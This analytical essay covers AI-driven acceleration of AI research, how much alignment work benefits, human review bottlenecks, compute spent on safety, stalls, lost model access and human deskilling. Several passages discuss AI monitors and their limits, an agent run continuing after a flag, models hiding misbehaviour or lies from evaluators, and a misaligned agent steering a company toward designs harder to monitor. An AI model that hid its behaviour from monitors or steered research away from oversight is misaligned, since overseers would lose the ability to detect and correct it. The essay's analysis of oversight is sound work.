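The best evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

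The public part of the case relies on an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. At 1.4, the 18-month window in the example would last about 13 months instead of nine.

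METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more chips, and part of the speed-up then comes from those chips. AI's share depends partly on how you count the chips, because the company buys some of them only because AI has made its researchers faster. The distinction still matters for the window to use AI for safety, since a company can't buy chips as quickly as it can copy a better model.

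Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. A model's capability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes labour and experiments. If those matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate for today to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

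Better models would then speed up the researchers who build the next ones, and the pace would keep rising. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and the extrapolation starts from a number that could be 1.3 or 3. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A company that plans around a nine-month window should therefore expect the window to shrink during the work.

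Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable given the report's subject, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

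The public also got a less precise account than METR did. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling attributable to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that measures its own pace this roughly may not know when the chance to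 use AI for safety has come, or when it is about to pass.

### Whether alignment research speeds up as much

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and it doesn't separate alignment from other research. One formula that Tadepalli uses gives some reason for hope. It makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Ten times the labour with the same computing power would then speed up progress about 3.5 times. Alignment research may need less computing power, because much of it is thinking, writing code and testing small models. With an illustrative labour exponent of 0.8, the same tenfold increase would speed it up 6.3 times. In that case, a shortage of chips would hold back capability research more than alignment research, and more alignment research would get done in the window as AI improved.

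The formula assumes that a day of an agent's labour is worth as much in alignment as elsewhere. This may not hold, because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models try to hide their misbehaviour (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). For example, an agent that makes a model look more honest may only have taught it to hide its lies better. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how much AI speeds up safety teams and other teams, and note that there is little data on this so far. Companies could start with a regular staff survey, which would take little effort.

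The answer will also differ from one alignment problem to another. Suppose one project consists of a hundred separate tests of how models behave under pressure, each taking two days. A hundred agents can finish it in two days. Another project has what Ord called serial depth, with ten two-week steps that researchers must take in order. That project takes 20 weeks with one agent or a thousand, unless each agent works faster. Testing safeguards on current models is mostly like the hundred tests. Theoretical work on what it means for an AI to have a goal is more like the ten steps, because researchers have to get past one central difficulty before they can usefully divide the rest.

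Work that can be done in parallel may still have to wait for better models if each piece is long. A team might need 50 realistic environments for testing agents, all of which can be built independently. If each takes a skilled person a month to build and agents are reliable only for a day's work, using more agents won't help. Researchers can get help sooner if they can divide each environment into day-long jobs. Otherwise they have to wait for an AI that can work alone for a month, which would also be closer to being too dangerous to use.

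If companies give AI agents whatever work agents do well, the easy parts of alignment could advance quickly while the hard parts make no progress. Outsiders may not notice. Agents could write a thousand respectable papers on methods that each explain half of what happens inside a model, but a hidden aim might lie in the half that nobody has explained. Company staff will probably choose most of the research directions, and they are likely to favour work they already find promising. Before agents can do much safety research, it makes sense for people to start on long projects whose steps must be done in order, and to break big problems into parts that early agents can help with.

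### How people become the slowest part

AI research can go only as fast as its slowest stage allows. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, says how much. If agents take over a share p of a job and do it s times as fast as people, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a research project that needs eight days of work, one day of review and one day of decisions. If agents do the work 20 times as fast, those eight days become 0.4, but people still need two days for the rest. The project takes 2.4 days. Infinitely fast agents would only bring it down to two.

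| What agents do, at 20 times human speed | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 days | 1 |
| The work | 2.4 days | 4.2 |
| The work and the review | 1.45 days | 6.9 |
| The work, the review and the decisions | 0.5 days | 20 |

Handing the review over to AI saves 0.95 days, and so does handing over the decisions. But the decisions are handed over last, when the work already takes so little time that the same saving almost triples its speed. Each person a company removes makes the delays from those who remain look larger by comparison. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so a typical session could finish about five times as fast if nobody had to answer.

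Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the handoff of AI research into work, review and decisions. The work itself has been handed over the most. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research staff were running 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In this scheme, an AI leads when it does most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result but no longer make most of the small choices.

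Review of AI agents' work is shifting to AI. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or about one for every million or more transcripts on the platform. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people choose which to read. These figures don't cover Anthropic's other platforms or the ordinary checks that staff make on their own agents' results.

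The low number isn't negligence in itself, because reading every flagged transcript at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time, and most would probably find little worth their attention. AI monitors can also do things that people can't, such as watching every agent around the clock. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave far more complete records than human researchers do, and that automation could free people to spend more time on oversight. But the system depends on AI monitors that may share the blind spots of the agents they watch, and Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later steps, in which AI summarises the flags and people read them.

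It also has little spare capacity for a surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, clearing them at the usual rate would take about two years. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but people can be slow to act even on a warning they have noticed. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

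People still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They also set the broad direction of research, though in one Anthropic project this was the only meaningful human contribution. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand these decisions to AI as well, because they think an early lead in AI could become permanent. Amdahl's law explains why companies would be tempted to do this, but it doesn't make it inevitable. If a release decision takes a day and comes up once a month, keeping a person in charge of it causes little delay. Companies face much more pressure to hand over the small decisions that hold up agents all day, including many of the judgements about which safety experiments to run and what their results mean.

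### Why a company might not use the window

Most researchers at AI companies now work on making models more capable. If it will make sense to assign most human-level AI systems doing research to alignment, it is unclear why companies don't already assign most of their human researchers to it. The simplest prediction is that companies will divide these systems between capabilities and alignment much as they divide their human researchers.

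Companies can reply that today's models aren't risky enough to justify giving up a commercial lead, while a model that could replace their research staff would be. This position is coherent, but companies will still be competing then. When one company builds such a model, its nearest rival may be only months behind, and "we have to stay ahead" will sound just as persuasive as it does now. Staff who believe it today would need a reason to stop believing it when competition is more intense than ever. A company that expects to change its priorities later could make that more credible by changing them a little now.

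A better reply is that the division of research effort may not need to change. Suppose a company gives alignment 5 percent of its research effort, and AI then makes all of its researchers ten times as productive. Alignment would also get ten times as much effort, and might benefit more than other research if it really does need fewer chips. The fixed share would be enough if alignment got harder no faster than AI's help grew. Nobody knows whether that would be the case, and a larger share would still improve the odds.

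Companies also have a strong commercial incentive to fix alignment failures that customers notice, because customers won't pay for agents that lie to them or delete their files. They have much less reason to study a failure that might appear only in a model two generations away, which is the kind the plan most needs them to prevent. OpenAI's two-week pause in July shows that a company will stop for a problem it can see. Its handling of the Superalignment pledge is less encouraging about problems that are still some years off.

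### How much computing power goes to safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI took about 12 percent.

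A single week is a small sample, and computing power isn't the only measure of effort. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents that cost about $4 an hour trained small models, so useful alignment research can be cheap. A constant share also buys more each year as spending grows. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If research spending has grown at the same rate, 6 percent now buys about four times as much as it did a year ago.

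Still, the figure gives some reason to doubt that a large shift towards safety will follow once AI can do research. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's capability work considerably by the summer, so the chance to use AI for safety had at least partly come, yet about 94 percent of research compute was still going to work other than safety. Anthropic could answer that its agents weren't yet good enough at alignment to use much more compute. It says it would expect its figures to change if the leading companies coordinated to slow down.

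Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the 6 percent figure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment was supposed to check how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). It now plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data and have them monitor measures like the 6 percent figure.

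Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such a check could work. A company would log every job its chips run, with the type of work, the user, the model and the hours, and auditors would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditors. That would be accurate enough to confirm a big change, such as the fall in capability research from 66 to 20 percent of all compute in their illustration, but it might not be enough to confirm that a small share of compute went to safety. People would also argue about how to sort some jobs, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better can count as both alignment research and product development.

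*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can get more computing power for safety research by taking it from capability research or from its customers. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety research longer to prepare, while taking it from customers doesn't change when those capabilities arrive. In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. These results are within a percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The percentages depend on assumptions about how much the extra compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. But the model suggests that a company could do a good deal for safety without falling behind its rivals if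 it was willing to serve its customers less.

Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of its resources to safety before it knows how well its safety methods will work. The exception is when safety work also makes models more capable, which Leike expected of an AI that can do alignment research.

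## If progress stalls, reverses or access is lost

AI progress is speeding up, so most people who postponed work until 2026 got a much better model to do it with. METR tracks this progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, Anthropic reports. The time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

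METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time of the horizons by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This suggests that the pace of progress is more certain than the claim that a particular model can do a 12-hour job.

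The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows the same acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, while models that don't reason in writing improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That 12-point gain in five months is about twice what a rate of 14 points a year would have given.

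The index also rose slowly between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126, and May 2024, when GPT-4o scored 129. A team that put off a cleanup in spring 2023 because it expected a far better model within a year would have been disappointed. GPT-4's score has a wide margin of error, so the true gain may have been larger, but progress can evidently slow for a year and then pick up again.

### What could stop it

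Anthropic has described several ways a longer stall might happen. Making models bigger might bring smaller and smaller gains. More data and computing power might never produce good research judgement, in which case developers would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the design that all leading models use. The world might also build chips, power grids and data centres too slowly, or a sudden shock might disrupt the supply of chips or electricity.

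Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve, with no sign of levelling off. This is good evidence about the next few months but weaker evidence about later years, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it does. The claim also covers only the capabilities Anthropic can measure, and judgement is hard to measure.

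METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic for the next year either, though Globaia notes in its summary of the assessment that METR changed its mind about this several times and may have missed something. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of computing power. This is evidence against the view of economists who expected such a shortage to block any large gain. A shortage could still slow progress later, as researchers get faster and compete for the same chips.

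Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months. But 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, where voters passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centres in November 2026. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45 percent of planned American capacity (Linford, 2026, *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout*). Developers can move some projects elsewhere, so the bans would probably delay new computing power more than prevent it.

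A plan to leave problems for future AI can miss its date even if progress continues. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The forecast is wide, since Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. The automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would still work under human supervision, so it could arrive well before full automation. But a company that needed AI to do all of its alignment research might have to wait until 2040, 12 years later.

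### A general stall

If the best models of late 2026 were still the best five years later, whether postponed software work got done would depend partly on why progress had stalled. If developers had run out of ways to improve their models, chips would still become more plentiful, and existing models would probably get cheaper to run. A team that had been waiting for cheaper labour to clean up its code could then go ahead, but a team that needed a more capable model would have to do the work itself. If the cause was a shortage of chips or electricity, the price of existing models could rise too, leaving both teams without the help they had waited for.

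Security flaws left unfixed would also become more dangerous over time. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, study repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked out what the repairs were for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Even if the best models stopped improving, downloadable models like this one could keep catching up and become affordable to more attackers. A team that had left a flaw for a future model to fix would then face a growing risk without a better model to help.

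The same five years would mostly be good for alignment. The more dangerous systems that researchers are preparing for wouldn't arrive either, so they could study one generation of models for years instead of months. Agents could keep working on the alignment problems they already handle well. OpenAI wouldn't have the powerful AI that Pachocki hopes will help with the missing theory of generalisation, but it would have more time to find the theory without it. Anthropic thinks a stall would give governments and societies more time to adapt than either of the other futures it describes.

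A stall could still hurt alignment research if investors lost interest and companies cut their safety teams. The stall might also end without warning. Progress slowed after GPT-4, then sped up again when developers released reasoning models. A company that had cut its safety research during the slowdown would have wasted the extra time.

### Better at tests but not at judgement

AI could keep improving at tasks that can be scored without improving in judgement. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

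Today's models have uneven abilities, which OpenAI calls a "jagged frontier". OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its index.

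Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Benchmark trends imply that in September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

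Agents can still be useful for longer work, since OpenAI's finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Staff may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the 80 percent figure matters more to someone who can't easily tell a success from a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if you can test its work, because you can throw away the failures and try again, but even an 80 percent success rate may be far too low if you have to trust the answer.

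None of this proves that models' judgement has stopped improving. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers rate the results. A year ago the models were "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Progress could therefore stall on these tasks alone for some time before anyone was sure it had.

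A stall would do only moderate harm to postponed software work. Agents would get better at repairs they can test, and people would still have to decide what a program should do. But agents would also write more code, which would give people more of those decisions to make.

The worst case for alignment plans is an uneven stall, in which AI keeps getting better at tasks developers can score while its judgement improves slowly or not at all. The tasks developers can score include dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's skill at scored tasks must double three more times before it becomes dangerous, and its judgement must do the same before it can judge safety research well. If skill doubles every four months and judgement every year, AI becomes dangerous in one year but takes three to become a good judge of safety research. If its judgement stops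 improving before then, it never becomes good enough to help with that research.

A company could still refuse to build the dangerous system. A general stall would remove the temptation to build it, because the company couldn't build a much more capable system anyway. But in an uneven stall, its products and its rivals' would keep improving, and giving up its own would cost it more each month.

### When a model gets worse

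Users can also lose a capability they already have. In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, gives the periods the company reported:

| Models | When some answers were worse |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | For 56.5 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August |
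| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August to 5 September |

Anthropic found three bugs, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose poorer responses more often. The company later added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models and closed the incident on 17 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

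In the worst hour, on 31 August, one of the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. That share understates the problem for agents, which make many requests to complete one task. If the bug had struck requests at random, a task of ten requests would have had an 83 percent chance of including at least one bad answer. The chance would be lower if the bad answers clustered among the same users.

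A software team can usually recover from a few weeks like this by running its tests again, switching to another company's model or waiting for a repair. Noticing the problem is harder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the worse answers at first looked like normal variation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the faults went unnoticed inside the company for too long. A team that had let Claude reorganise its code that August would have had reason to check the work.

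Alignment research could suffer more from a hidden regression. If an AI monitor got slightly worse at spotting bad behaviour, it would raise fewer alarms, and its developers might take the drop as a sign of better behaviour. They might never find the fault, and if they did, they would have to repeat a month of safety tests. A company can reduce this risk by regularly testing its monitors on planted examples of bad behaviour, though this works best for kinds of misbehaviour people already know about.

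A newer model can also be worse for a particular job. Gas Town failed under a later model, although its maker had expected later models to fix it. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4.20 scored 152 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149 in April. The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be chance. A team can't assume that the next version of its model will be better at everything, so it is safer to test the new version before giving up the old one.

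### When the model exists but you can't use it

A model may become unavailable because its maker retires it, restricts it or charges more than a user can pay. An outage can also make it unavailable for a few hours, which is a nuisance to a team cleaning up old code but can be serious for one whose website has just failed and whose staff need an agent to find out why.

Model retirement is permanent, and it has already limited research. When METR (2026) revised its time horizon measurements in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models from its earlier measurements, partly because the public could no longer use some of the others. METR could still estimate the trend from the remaining models. A safety assessment might be harder to correct. If it relied on experiments with a retired model and somebody later found a flaw in them, outside researchers couldn't rerun them. The company could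 avoid this by keeping the old model and letting auditors use it.

Companies also restrict access to some of their most capable systems. According to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in November 2026 but limited Mythos, a version without the same safeguards, to vetted groups. There are good reasons to restrict a model that can help people attack computers, but a team that leaves its security problems for the next model may not get access to it.

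High prices can exclude people just as effectively. Some AI researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. A year at that rate would cost more than $8 million. The price of a given ability may fall, but a small team that plans to use agents as OpenAI does can't count on being able to afford them when it needs them.

A government order could cut off a whole country's access to a model at once, which for users would be much like the model's sudden retirement. Depending on the order, the developer might still be able to use the model internally, so the developer's own alignment research could continue while outside researchers lost the means to check it. The order might also make the public safer if the model was dangerous. Losing access is bad for nearly everyone who has postponed software work, but its effect on alignment depends on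 who loses access and why.

The simplest protection against losing access is to download an open model such as GLM 5.3, which a team can keep running for as long as it has the hardware. The model may be less capable than the best ones, so the team should find out in advance which of its postponed repairs the model can do.

### Slowing down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown is like a general stall, except that people choose when it starts and can end it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

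This would suit the plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Each limit would give people a reason to stop and examine the next model before building or deploying it. But somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, which people and AI both find hard to judge.

Altman and Brockman also needed a way to measure how capable a model is. They suggested Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

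That last objection is especially serious for anyone counting on AI to help with alignment. If companies could no longer improve their models' general ability to predict text, they might put more effort into skills that can be scored, such as coding, and judgement might fall further behind. A badly chosen limit could then help cause the uneven stall that makes alignment plans most likely to fail.

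Even a well-chosen limit would delay the helper along with the danger. In the earlier example, the danger arrived after one year and the helper after three. If everything went at half speed, the danger would arrive after two years and the helper after six. People would get an extra year to prepare, but the time they faced the danger without the helper would grow from two years to four. A slowdown works much better if it delays dangerous skills while judgement keeps improving, but nobody has shown that developers can separate the two that cleanly.

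How much AI can help with alignment during a pause depends on when the pause starts. A pause that starts once AI can help, but before it is too dangerous to use, gives people time to use that help. During an earlier pause, they would have to rely on weaker AI. Pausing early may still be better, since people who wait for the right moment could easily misjudge it and pause too late.

A pause could also end badly if companies kept adding chips while they waited. At the current rate of growth, the computing power they add each quarter would quadruple in 18 months. A company that then resumed training with all its accumulated computing power might make a much bigger jump than the one it postponed, and the generation-by-generation plan needs small jumps. Gradually rising limits would reduce this danger, as long as companies kept to them.

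Anthropic says a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI as another obstacle to monitoring a slowdown. A large data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors would also need to know what its chips were doing.

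The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a different proposal in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but argues that a company that wants one should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard thinks this would keep the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. The proposal would also give outside safety researchers a better model to work with. But rivals could use the same model to catch up with its maker and then overtake it, so the frontier might advance anyway.

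Current AI agents could use some of the extra time to reduce known kinds of misbehaviour, and people could use it to build better tests, read more of the records that agents leave and set up the inspections that a longer pause would need. Much of this work is held up by a shortage of people's time and doesn't need a more capable model. But the missing theory of generalisation may depend on more powerful AI. If it does, a pause of a year or two would leave companies better prepared but still without the theory. They would then have to decide whether to build the more powerful AI without it.

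## The human abilities that have to be kept

When a deferral plan fails, people have to take back the work they left to AI, and they can do that only if they still know how. They need five abilities, each of which guards against a different failure.

Someone has to be able to read and repair a system without the AI that wrote it. Otherwise a team that loses access to its model, or gets a worse one, can't fix its own website. Someone has to be able to judge whether research is sound, because agents can produce a safety assessment that is convincing and wrong. People also have to be able to choose what to work on. If agents choose, alignment research may drift towards problems that come with a score, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that a misaligned agent could steer a company towards designs that are harder to monitor. People have to be able to notice that something is wrong and stop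 it, since AI monitors don't catch everything. Someone also has to train successors, or these abilities will disappear as the people who have them retire.

### How automation takes away practice

Long before AI could write code, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how people lose such abilities. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of the job they know how to, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

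Taking over from an automated system is a skill, and operators who only watch the system don't get to practise it. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. After a long time without practice, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Strange readings are then hard to interpret, because they could come from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than the everyday job did.

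Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. People learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A programmer who gets a call about a failing website, after agents have made hundreds of changes in a week, has had no chance to get a feel for its current state.

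In 1983, former manual operators ran many automated plants, and some people worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators wouldn't have. Software may now be in the same position. Most people who supervise coding agents learned to program by hand. A company might see them do well and conclude that supervising agents works, when it works only for people with training that beginners no longer get.

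Watching a machine is also hard. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that if engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person who has to judge whether those decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task". People who review alignment research done by AI could end up in this position.

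Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. This complicates any plan to leave problems for more capable AI. As agents improve, people step in less often and are less prepared when they have to.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced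 with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It appeared in all four centres, though its size varied greatly, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. *Augmentation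 or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skills in this way.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which doctors can record without waiting for laboratory results. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

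| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their results before and after using it didn't clearly differ once adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no clear change across the three periods. The trial wasn't randomised, because every doctor went through the periods in the same order. It also couldn't rule out a modest loss, since the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI could have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher than before.

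Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no clear benefit from AI, so they had little reason to start relying on it. In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection held up over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss.

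If people regain unused skills quickly, a software team that loses its AI agents can still finish a postponed cleanup, though more slowly at first. But a team whose website is under attack needs those skills the same day.

### Learning with the answer at hand

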